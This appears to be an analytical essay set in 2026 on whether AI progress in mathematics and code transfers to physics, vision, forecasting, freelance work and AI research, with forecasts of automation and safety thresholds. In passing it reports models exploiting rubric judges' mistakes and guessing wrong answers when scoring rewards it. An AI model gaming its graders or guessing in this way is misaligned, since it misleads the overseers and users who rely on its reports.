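The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows barely faster than *n*, reaching at most *n* to the power 1 + *ε*, where *ε* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* such pairs, where *δ* stays fixed, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The construction relies on algebraic number theory, which studies factorization in number systems that extend the whole numbers. So even the first of these results drew on a branch of mathematics far from geometry.

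OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. It may still have been trained on many mathematics problems, as reasoning models usually are.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. According to Alberto, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems, apparently including some Millennium Prize problems, without success.

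Five weeks later OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a newer model and a good deal of steering by staff, who told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which took about 50 hours. Staff then reassigned agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Solving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Both the model and the effort had changed since August, so it's hard to tell how much of the success came from greater ability.

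The October results needed far less computing, averaging about three hours of ordinary reasoning each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One computer-checked proof shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could rule out zeros in only a thin sliver of the region in question. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model mostly constructed general arguments rather than searching for a single object that a program could score.

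Three more results came on October 26. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the standard account of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. OpenAI withheld it at first while a committee of five physicists checked it. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that the committee accepted the proof in November.

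The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his own grasp of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

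### Is mathematics one domain or many?

Models made progress on operator algebras, sphere packing and fluid equations within a few months, although AI companies probably did not build a separate training programme for each. This would be strong evidence against the tributary model if every branch of mathematics were a separate domain.

A defender of the tributary model can reasonably treat mathematical proof as one large domain in which companies trained their models directly. A domain depends partly on how people judge success, and the proof checker Lean checks a proof about fluids in the same way as a proof about graphs. Pretraining also covers the research literature of every branch of mathematics. But the defender can't then explain a later failure in topology by calling topology a separate domain.

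Gains may also appear to spread outward from discrete mathematics partly because people test AI more heavily there and so notice its progress there first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, for example, initially leaned toward combinatorics and number theory because Epoch AI found the most problems that a program could check in those fields.

Success rates for each branch of mathematics would be more informative than a list of successes. If the model had solved 15% of the combinatorics problems in October but only 2% of those about differential equations, and mathematicians had rated the two sets equally hard, that would suggest separate skills. Similar rates would suggest a shared skill. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on which problems its agents failed to solve.

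Mathematics and code look like separate domains, despite their similarities. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page reported that GPT-6 Astra had set a record on Epoch's mathematics scale but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software scale, even though Astra had the higher general score.

Solving problems is also only part of mathematics. Brown said in August that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. According to Scientific American, the key step in one Astra result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credits the model more with patience in assembling pieces than with deep insight. This may be too harsh, since human mathematicians also combine earlier ideas. According to Alberto, Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that Fable had found its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by brute force. However,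 The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Tao, in an October lecture, called problem-solving only a means to the broader ends of mathematics.

If AI really is much better at proving conjectures than at posing them, the gap fits the tributary model, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a conjecture is interesting. But the single-level view can also explain the gap if posing good conjectures is harder than proving them. Most mathematicians would probably agree that it is, so the gap does little to decide between the two models.

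### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is the natural next place to look, because physicists use much of the same mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to black holes. An expert in the right speciality could typically solve one in a day or less. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The collection was not filtered to remove problems that AI could solve, so it is closer to a sample of real work than to a list of AI's weaknesses.

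One problem requires adapting a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the paper, change the equations, solve them numerically near points where they break down, and give a number. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Each system worked alone from a single prompt and could run code. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Astra failed only to find the equation behind a given curve, a problem that none of the others solved. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in the human solutions. Each system took the test only once, so small differences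 between their scores mean little.

Models progressed quickly on the problems. Understanding AI reports that Suvrat Raju, who helped lead the project, presented preliminary results in September in which leading models solved about 60% of them. Raju doesn't plan a second version because the contributors had already supplied the hardest well-defined calculations they could.

The problems were new, but the models had been trained in physics. According to Understanding AI, some physics students earn $80 to $100 an hour writing training problems for data companies. Without the web, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems, including some that depend on formulas from specialist papers, so they must have learned much of that literature in pretraining. Calculations with a numerical answer also suit reinforcement learning. The tributary model can therefore explain the result, as can the single-level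 view.

The contrast between calculation and the rest of a physicist's work is more telling. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. Physicists normally reach that stage late, after they have constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and made the question calculable. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that he is about 95% finished by the time he has a calculation to do.

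In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI systems asked to propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. The systems are also not good at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one still worth solving, as a good researcher would. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have different ones. *PHYRD* (2026) gives the impressions some support. This benchmark has 63 problems about reproducing published results and 43 about extending them to new conditions, and the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

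### Forecasting and freelance work

Predicting world events is very different from proving theorems. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically a tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

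Better general models probably account for some of this, but forecasting also suits direct training because every question eventually has a definite answer. Developers don't have to wait for new answers. They can take a model whose training data ends in June and train it on questions about July events whose outcomes are already known. Engineers also build systems around the models that search the news and combine several predictions. AFP reported in October that start-ups were betting on AI forecasting, so people were working on this domain directly.

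Paid freelance work is a broader test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often reviewers judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

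This is perhaps the best evidence for the single-level view. Freelance projects vary widely, few have answers that a program can check, and a developer could hardly prepare for each kind separately. An agent also has to understand what the client wants and produce something usable, and neither is much like proving a theorem.

But AI companies had been buying practice environments for many kinds of work. They may not have needed to target freelancing if they were already training models to use spreadsheets, design software and web browsers. Programming skill can also help with work that doesn't look like programming. An agent that codes well can write a script to resize 500 product photographs or turn measurements into a three-dimensional model. In that case the gain does come from code, but it wouldn't extend to jobs that no script can do. Comparing scores on projects that need programming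 with scores on those that don't would show how much of the gain comes from programming skill.

### The silly failures, two years on

Some of the failures in Karpathy's 2024 note on jagged intelligence involved text, such as miscounting letters, and others involved images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) came closest to retesting them in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected widely shared examples of elementary mistakes, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

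The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. In every family of related questions, they got at least one answer right within four attempts. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on all repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a business that wants to run a task thousands of times without supervision.

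The test somewhat understates how well models do on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong in May or June 2026. Even so, the leading models now rarely make mistakes like those in Karpathy's text examples.

The visual weakness has lasted longer. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, but longer reasoning also helped much less on visual questions than on text questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

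### Looking at a room

The gap is much wider when a model has to understand what is happening in a scene. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 522 questions about photographs and video clips that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car will fit between two others or why someone stops running after a bus. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% when it couldn't see the photographs and clips.

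*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test, shows some of the questions that leading models failed on all three attempts. One is about a photograph of a library shelf with visible gaps. Asked whether two more of the white books would fit, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly said there was too little space. The marking can be strict. For a painting of a traveller on a path, the correct answer is that he came in from the bottom edge, and all three models were marked wrong for answering "the lower-left side". But people also gave free-form answers, so strict marking can't easily explain a gap of 40 points.

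Three of the systems in the physics test also took this one. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Physics, with web | Physics, without web | Visual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 92 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 92 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68 | 62 | 41.6 |

When the models can use the web in physics, they rank in the same order on both tests, as the single-level view predicts. But the gaps between them differ. Opus leads Gemini by 24 points in physics but by only 3 in visual scenes, which is within the margin of error. Astra leads Opus by 9 points in visual scenes, but they tie in physics without the web. This evidence is only suggestive, because scores above 90% leave little room for differences and the physics test has only 50 problems.

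Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. In 53%, the model misperceived something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. In another 41%, it failed to infer something the picture didn't show, such as a person's motive. Only 5% were mistakes in reasoning from the right facts. This may be why progress in mathematics helps so little here. A model that misjudges the gap on a shelf can still be wrong about the books even if its reasoning is correct. In the experiments, more reasoning and tools for manipulating the images brought models only slightly closer to human performance.

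How hard a task is for people is clearly no guide to how hard it is for AI, but Moravec never assumed it was in his version of the single-level view. Understanding a scene at a glance would be another of his high peaks, the abilities hardest for machines to match, alongside hand-eye coordination.

The tributary model needs a more specific explanation than missing feedback alone, because a program can easily check whether a model counted the right number of mugs. Training may include too few such questions, since somebody has to look at each photograph and write down the answer, or models may lose important detail when they convert an image into a form they can process.

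Visual understanding is improving. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the visual scenes, although a version of it proved a 50-year-old conjecture in about an hour. GPT-6 Sol reached only 31%, but GPT-6.1 Sol reached 47%. Claude rose from 24% with Opus 4.8 to 31% with Opus 5 and 45% with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's uneven rise could come from work aimed at vision or from a general improvement that crossed some threshold.

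### Admitting ignorance

Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates how often, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

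Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 400 and gives 236 wrong answers. The second guesses on 4% and gives 16. A test that counts only correct answers gives them the same score.

No single ranking of general ability could predict differences this large between models that are all near the top. The differences fit the idea that a model's behaviour depends on what its developer rewards. If a developer gives a model a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying it doesn't know, the model learns to guess, because a guess can raise its score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure.

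Judging when not to answer is a skill, and customers who rely on a model's answers need it to have that skill, whatever causes it to guess. A defender of the single-level view could object that guessing is a habit rather than an ability. The objection is partly right, since a model might detect its own uncertainty and answer anyway.

### Robots, novels and laboratories

There is less evidence about physical skills. On RoboDojo, the simulated robot-arm test described earlier, Claude's score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The scores alone don't show whether Anthropic had trained the newer model to control robots. They are also a poor guide to performance in a kitchen or a warehouse, where objects slip, parts wear out and a failed attempt may break something.

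Gains in writing are hard to measure because there is no generally accepted test of its quality. Alberto asks how writers would feel if a newspaper feature that AI wrote in 23.6 seconds won a Pulitzer Prize, or if ChatGPT won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In 2026 this was still hypothetical for writers, while mathematicians were experiencing the equivalent. Prizes are a crude measure, since juries may not accept AI entries and models' prose could have improved considerably without winning any. If writing has lagged, the lack of a reliable check on quality, discussed in the previous section, is a likelier cause than neglect.

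The gap between knowing and doing is clearest in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, where help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, well before the other results in this section, so newer ones might do better. The trial also measured how well models coach beginners, not how well AI could run an experiment itself. Mint reports that the computer scientist Hector Zenil and the AI researcher James Evans envisage, as a future possibility, AI systems with robots that form hypotheses, test them and begin again.

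### Why the order of events isn't enough

Most of the fields that advanced in 2026 did so after AI became very good at mathematics and code. The earlier gains may have caused the later ones, or AI may simply have been trained on those fields later.

If a company's models get much better at proofs in spring and at bookkeeping in autumn, the dates and scores alone don't establish whether the first gain caused the second. Training on proofs may have taught the models to check their work, which then helped with bookkeeping. Or the company may have bought 5,000 bookkeeping exercises in summer. A larger pretraining run may also have improved both skills, with the bookkeeping gain showing up later only because nobody tested it until autumn.

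There is public evidence of direct work in several of these fields. Data companies pay physics students to write problems, start-ups build forecasting systems, and AI companies buy practice environments for office work. This doesn't show that the direct work produced the gains. Physics scores might have risen nearly as much without the students' problems, because much of the relevant skill is mathematical.

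The areas where models lag are ambiguous evidence in the same way. Models remain far behind people at understanding visual scenes, but training on mathematics and code may still have improved their vision. GPT-6 Astra might have scored 45% instead of 53.6% without training on mathematics. Only OpenAI could test this, by training a second version without mathematics.

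## What does the answer change about forecasts of automated AI research and work?

The boldest forecasts of AI progress assume four steps. AI that codes well takes over AI research, automated research produces better AI, better AI becomes able to do every kind of work, and that ability changes the economy. Transfer between domains matters at only some of these steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Does it need transfer? |
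|---|---|---|
| Better coding to automated AI research | AI also learns to choose experiments and interpret results | Some, from coding to research judgement |
| Automated research to better AI | Research speeds up faster than new ideas become harder to find | No |
| Better AI to ability in every field | Improvements spread to neglected fields, or somebody trains AI for each field | Only if nobody trains AI for each field |
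| Ability in every field to a changed economy | Organisations adopt AI and reorganise around it | No |

Someone who accepts the tributary model could still expect AI to surpass people at everything within a few years, and someone who holds the single-level view could expect the economy to take decades to change.

### From coding to research

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet, but that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

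Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

The overall gain in research speed is limited by the tasks AI hasn't sped up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets only twice as much done, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

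Much of the remaining work is judgement about which experiments to run. To measure this judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's own choice 51% of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Because Anthropic picked the moments by how well the researcher had done, neither set shows whether Claude's judgement is better than a person's. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgement is improving.

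Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research needs less of this judgement than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, and proving conjectures is only part of their work. AI companies mainly want cheaper training and smarter models, whether or not anyone understands why a method works. Patel notes that researchers had identified the transformer's main ingredient before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. A tireless system that connects existing ideas might find many similar improvements. Patel therefore expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

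If AI research is this checkable, the first step needs little transfer, because developers can train models on research directly. Cindy Wu objects that somebody has to define success, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

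Text prediction is an incomplete measure, though. In Jared Kaplan's comparison, o1 was hardly better at it than GPT-4o despite being much more capable, so an automated researcher that judged models only by text prediction would have seen almost no difference between them. The video game measure is closer to what Patel needs, because it tests learning rather than stored knowledge.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

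The best public evidence on the first two steps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

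METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it.

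Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends beyond well-specified tasks to broader and vaguer ones, but it also says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

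Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year in every domain and now gain 20 in the checkable ones. The single-level view implies that they now gain 20 everywhere, while the strict tributary model implies that they still gain 10 elsewhere if all the extra effort went into checkable domains. METR's estimate is compatible with both.

### Will research keep getting faster?

A feedback loop in AI research doesn't need gains to transfer to distant fields, because AI only has to get better at AI research. But to overcome diminishing returns, research productivity has to grow faster than the amount of research each improvement requires. For example, if each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, the first takes 12 months, and each makes AI researchers three times as productive, then the second takes 8 months and the third just over 5. If each improvement makes them only one and a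 half times as productive, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the loop will take off soon. In a September 2026 post, summarised by Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, Naam argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research and that there was no sign yet that progress had sped up. He expected each gain in capability to produce a smaller gain in research speed, and further acceleration to take exponentially more money and computing power.

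METR's report, published two months later, is evidence against the last reason, at least at one company and on checkable tasks, but the other reasons remain. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the one before.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a longer timeline in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in the next three years at 10–20% and gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. The loop would have to run for a long time on a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is weak. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a loop above 50%. He expects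 that once AI does the research, models will quickly stop needing so much data.

Their disagreement about data is close to the disagreement about the tributary model. If each field needs its own real-world data, a fixed supply will hold AI back in many fields, however good the research is, but if better methods let a model learn a new field from a few examples, the same supply will cover many more fields.

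### Hanson's library of skills

In November 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that even a surge in AI's mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy. Drawing on human education, he argues that a country wouldn't get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because there is too little demand for the advice and being good at mathematics doesn't make people productive enough in other professions. It might still work fairly well to train students only in mathematics and give the best of them the country's most important jobs, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily.

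If developers make AI superb in a few areas, will it then learn everything else far more easily, or will they have to put a lot of work into each area? Hanson says this question was already familiar when he began to study AI in 1984. The answer depends partly on why some people are smarter than others. Smarter people may have a few general abilities that help them learn anything faster, or they may have better brain hardware that lets them apply the same large library of inherited skills more quickly and reliably.

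Hanson favors the hardware explanation. If he is right, there is no small set of general tricks for an AI to learn from mathematics and code. Training in those subjects adds knowledge of them but leaves the AI's other knowledge unchanged, so it can't learn most other jobs much faster than before.

Hanson also questions the recent acceleration, which he says could be a one-time jump or the result of developers training for the measurements. He adds that AI has made little progress in most jobs and that AI companies' revenue from customers has levelled off. Economists would expect the total wages of programmers to rise if AI had made them much more productive, but he says those wages haven't noticeably risen.

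This economic evidence is weaker than the argument about skills. One reader replied that the quicker companies began adapting only about six months ago and haven't yet been through an annual hiring plan. Flat wages are also ambiguous, because companies would spend the same on programmers as before if AI doubled each programmer's output, the price of software halved and customers bought twice as much. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, so any levelling off must be recent. AI agents have also improved greatly at the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

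The argument from hardware also has a gap. An AI's closest equivalent to brain hardware is its network design and learning method, which AI researchers work on. Practice at mathematics may not improve these directly. But if it produces AI that can do AI research, that research could improve them, which on Hanson's account would help with everything.

Hanson would rather not have policy depend on anyone's estimate, including his own. He proposes that AI companies carry liability insurance of around $100 billion per event. The premiums would slow or stop development if insurers thought the risk was high, and would hardly matter if they thought it was low.

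### Coverage without transfer

The strongest reply to Hanson is that every field does need its own work, but AI will do it. Patel points out that GPT-6 is also a narrow system. It can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos, yet it does nearly everything better than GPT-3. He imagines automated researchers making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Much of that progress came from people with no expertise in the fields that benefited. Patel describes a study with Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work, so automated ones could too. In a passage Smith quotes, Patel also expects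 automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as exist now, with each engineer doing about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

Suppose there are 500 neglected fields and that each needs 40 years of one engineer's work to build the data, graders and practice environments. That is 20,000 years of work. A company with 1,000 human engineers would need 20 years. With 1,000 automated engineers, each doing 50 times as much, it would need about five months. AI would then cover all 500 fields, even though no skill in this example transfers from one field to another.

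This is a serious problem for anyone who infers slow progress from the tributary model. But the evidence is much better for pretraining data than for graders. A researcher can filter web pages about medicine without knowing any medicine, while a grader for medical advice has to distinguish good advice from bad. Models trained against rubrics learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and automated engineers could very quickly build graders that make such mistakes.

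### What would stay slow

Some of the information a field needs isn't written down anywhere. David Hugh-Jones's *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) emphasises tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but can't fully put into words. Nobody knows how well this knowledge transfers between settings, for example from a town planner in Leeds to one in Bristol. Hugh-Jones expects AI to master fields slowly, one by one. He suggests distinguishing "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person.

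Automated engineers would speed up the engineering work, but the company would still need to observe skilled people at work and let AI practise on real cases. Some of those cases take a long time to produce results, and a field that needs ten years of results would still take at least ten years. If each of the 500 fields also needed 18 months of real-world results, and the company worked on all of them at once, the project would take about 23 months instead of five, and more engineers would barely shorten it.

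Anthropic similarly argues that no amount of intelligence makes it possible to learn quickly what a drug does over decades of use, or to hold an election before the constitution allows. It expects robotics to follow soon after recursive self-improvement, and thinks more powerful AI might help run more productive clinical trials. But it says that for most people, the bottlenecks will determine how fast things change.

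So the delay would vary widely between fields. Bookkeeping, where records exist and mistakes show up within weeks, could follow soon after mathematics. Drug safety, child-rearing and foreign policy could lag by many years, even if AI researchers were superb.

### One curve or two?

Anthropic is more confident about transfer than most of this evidence warrants. In its essay, Anthropic says that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones like code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that the curve hasn't bent. It expects the skills of an AI that can automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science. It also suggests that AI might develop research taste after failing at it for a while, as happened with explaining jokes.

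The philosopher Toby Ord objects that tasks nobody can check automatically may follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. Early results might not reveal the difference. Suppose successive models score 30, 45, 60 and 75 on checkable tasks, and 30, 42, 48 and 51 on the rest. Someone who saw only the first two models would think both scores were rising at similar rates.

Anthropic's measurements don't test this very well. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but these were programming tasks, and another copy of Claude judged whether each succeeded. The tasks were called open-ended because the engineer didn't know the answer in advance, but it is still fairly easy to find out whether the program works.

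Public data suggest that progress doesn't follow a single curve, even on tasks a computer can score. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which is based on unusual machine learning problems. This counts against Anthropic's claim but doesn't directly support Ord's, because a program scores WeirdML too.

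In mathematics, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new areas of study. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. This shows how far AI can get without them, but not whether it will develop them.

An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the maker of mathematics videos, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark, and he was right. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also treats tasks that can't be verified as the main uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he gave a 90% chance in February that AI would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within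 ten years. He thought models were already generalising well beyond what developers can verify, and that even if this generalisation failed, AI would still master every verifiable task.

### When AI can do the job

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the slowest stage comes after AI has acquired an ability. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he describes four stages: models gain a capability, companies turn it into products, early users experiment, and organisations restructure around it. He says the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

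Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their central steam engines with electric ones and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, and to reorganize buildings, the workforce and labour laws accordingly. Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that recursive self-improvement could break this pattern, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

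Hanson also expects automation to take decades, but for a different reason, and we should be able to tell whether he or Narayanan is right. If AI still can't process an insurance claim correctly when given the files and tools, the delay comes from what it has yet to learn, as Hanson thinks. If it can, but insurers keep using people, the delay comes from the organisation, as Narayanan thinks. Knowing whether gains transfer would then do little to improve a forecast of jobs.

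Smith reads the history differently. He cites studies of electrification and computerised machines to argue that once a technology becomes worth adopting in some part of the economy, productivity there rises very fast and the change is over fairly quickly. The whole economy can still take decades to change if industries reach that point at different times, as the tributary model predicts. Narayanan's 40 years is also an uncertain guide because AI can at least draft plans for redesigning a factory, which an electric motor couldn't, though managers, workers and regulators still have to agree to them.

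### Separate tests for separate dangers

AI developers' safety policies typically set separate thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model that crosses a threshold needs extra safeguards against that danger.

Some of the reasons for this have nothing to do with transfer. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it from a keyboard, while someone making a pathogen also needs materials and practical skill. Defending against a pathogen is also slower, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than writing a patch. Even so, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and that patching them then became the bottleneck.

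The two views differ on whether one test can replace another. If the single-level view were exactly right, a developer could measure a model's general ability once and know where it stood on every threshold. Under the tributary model, a low score in cybersecurity is weak evidence about ability in biology, particularly if the developer has just added training in one of them.

Even correlations as strong as those between benchmark scores leave large prediction errors. Zhu's predictions of scores on tests of paid work were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose predictions of dangerous biological skill were about as accurate, and a model's general score predicted a result half a standard deviation below the danger threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model would still have about a one in seven chance of being over the threshold. That is far too high for a developer to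 skip the biology test. A high general score is still a reason to run the test sooner, and a jump in coding is a good reason to retest hacking, which uses many of the same skills.

Automated AI research is the hardest of these dangers to test with a benchmark, because the test would have to measure how much faster a whole company is moving. Companies have relied on surveys of their staff instead. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk, partly because the survey behind it had a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

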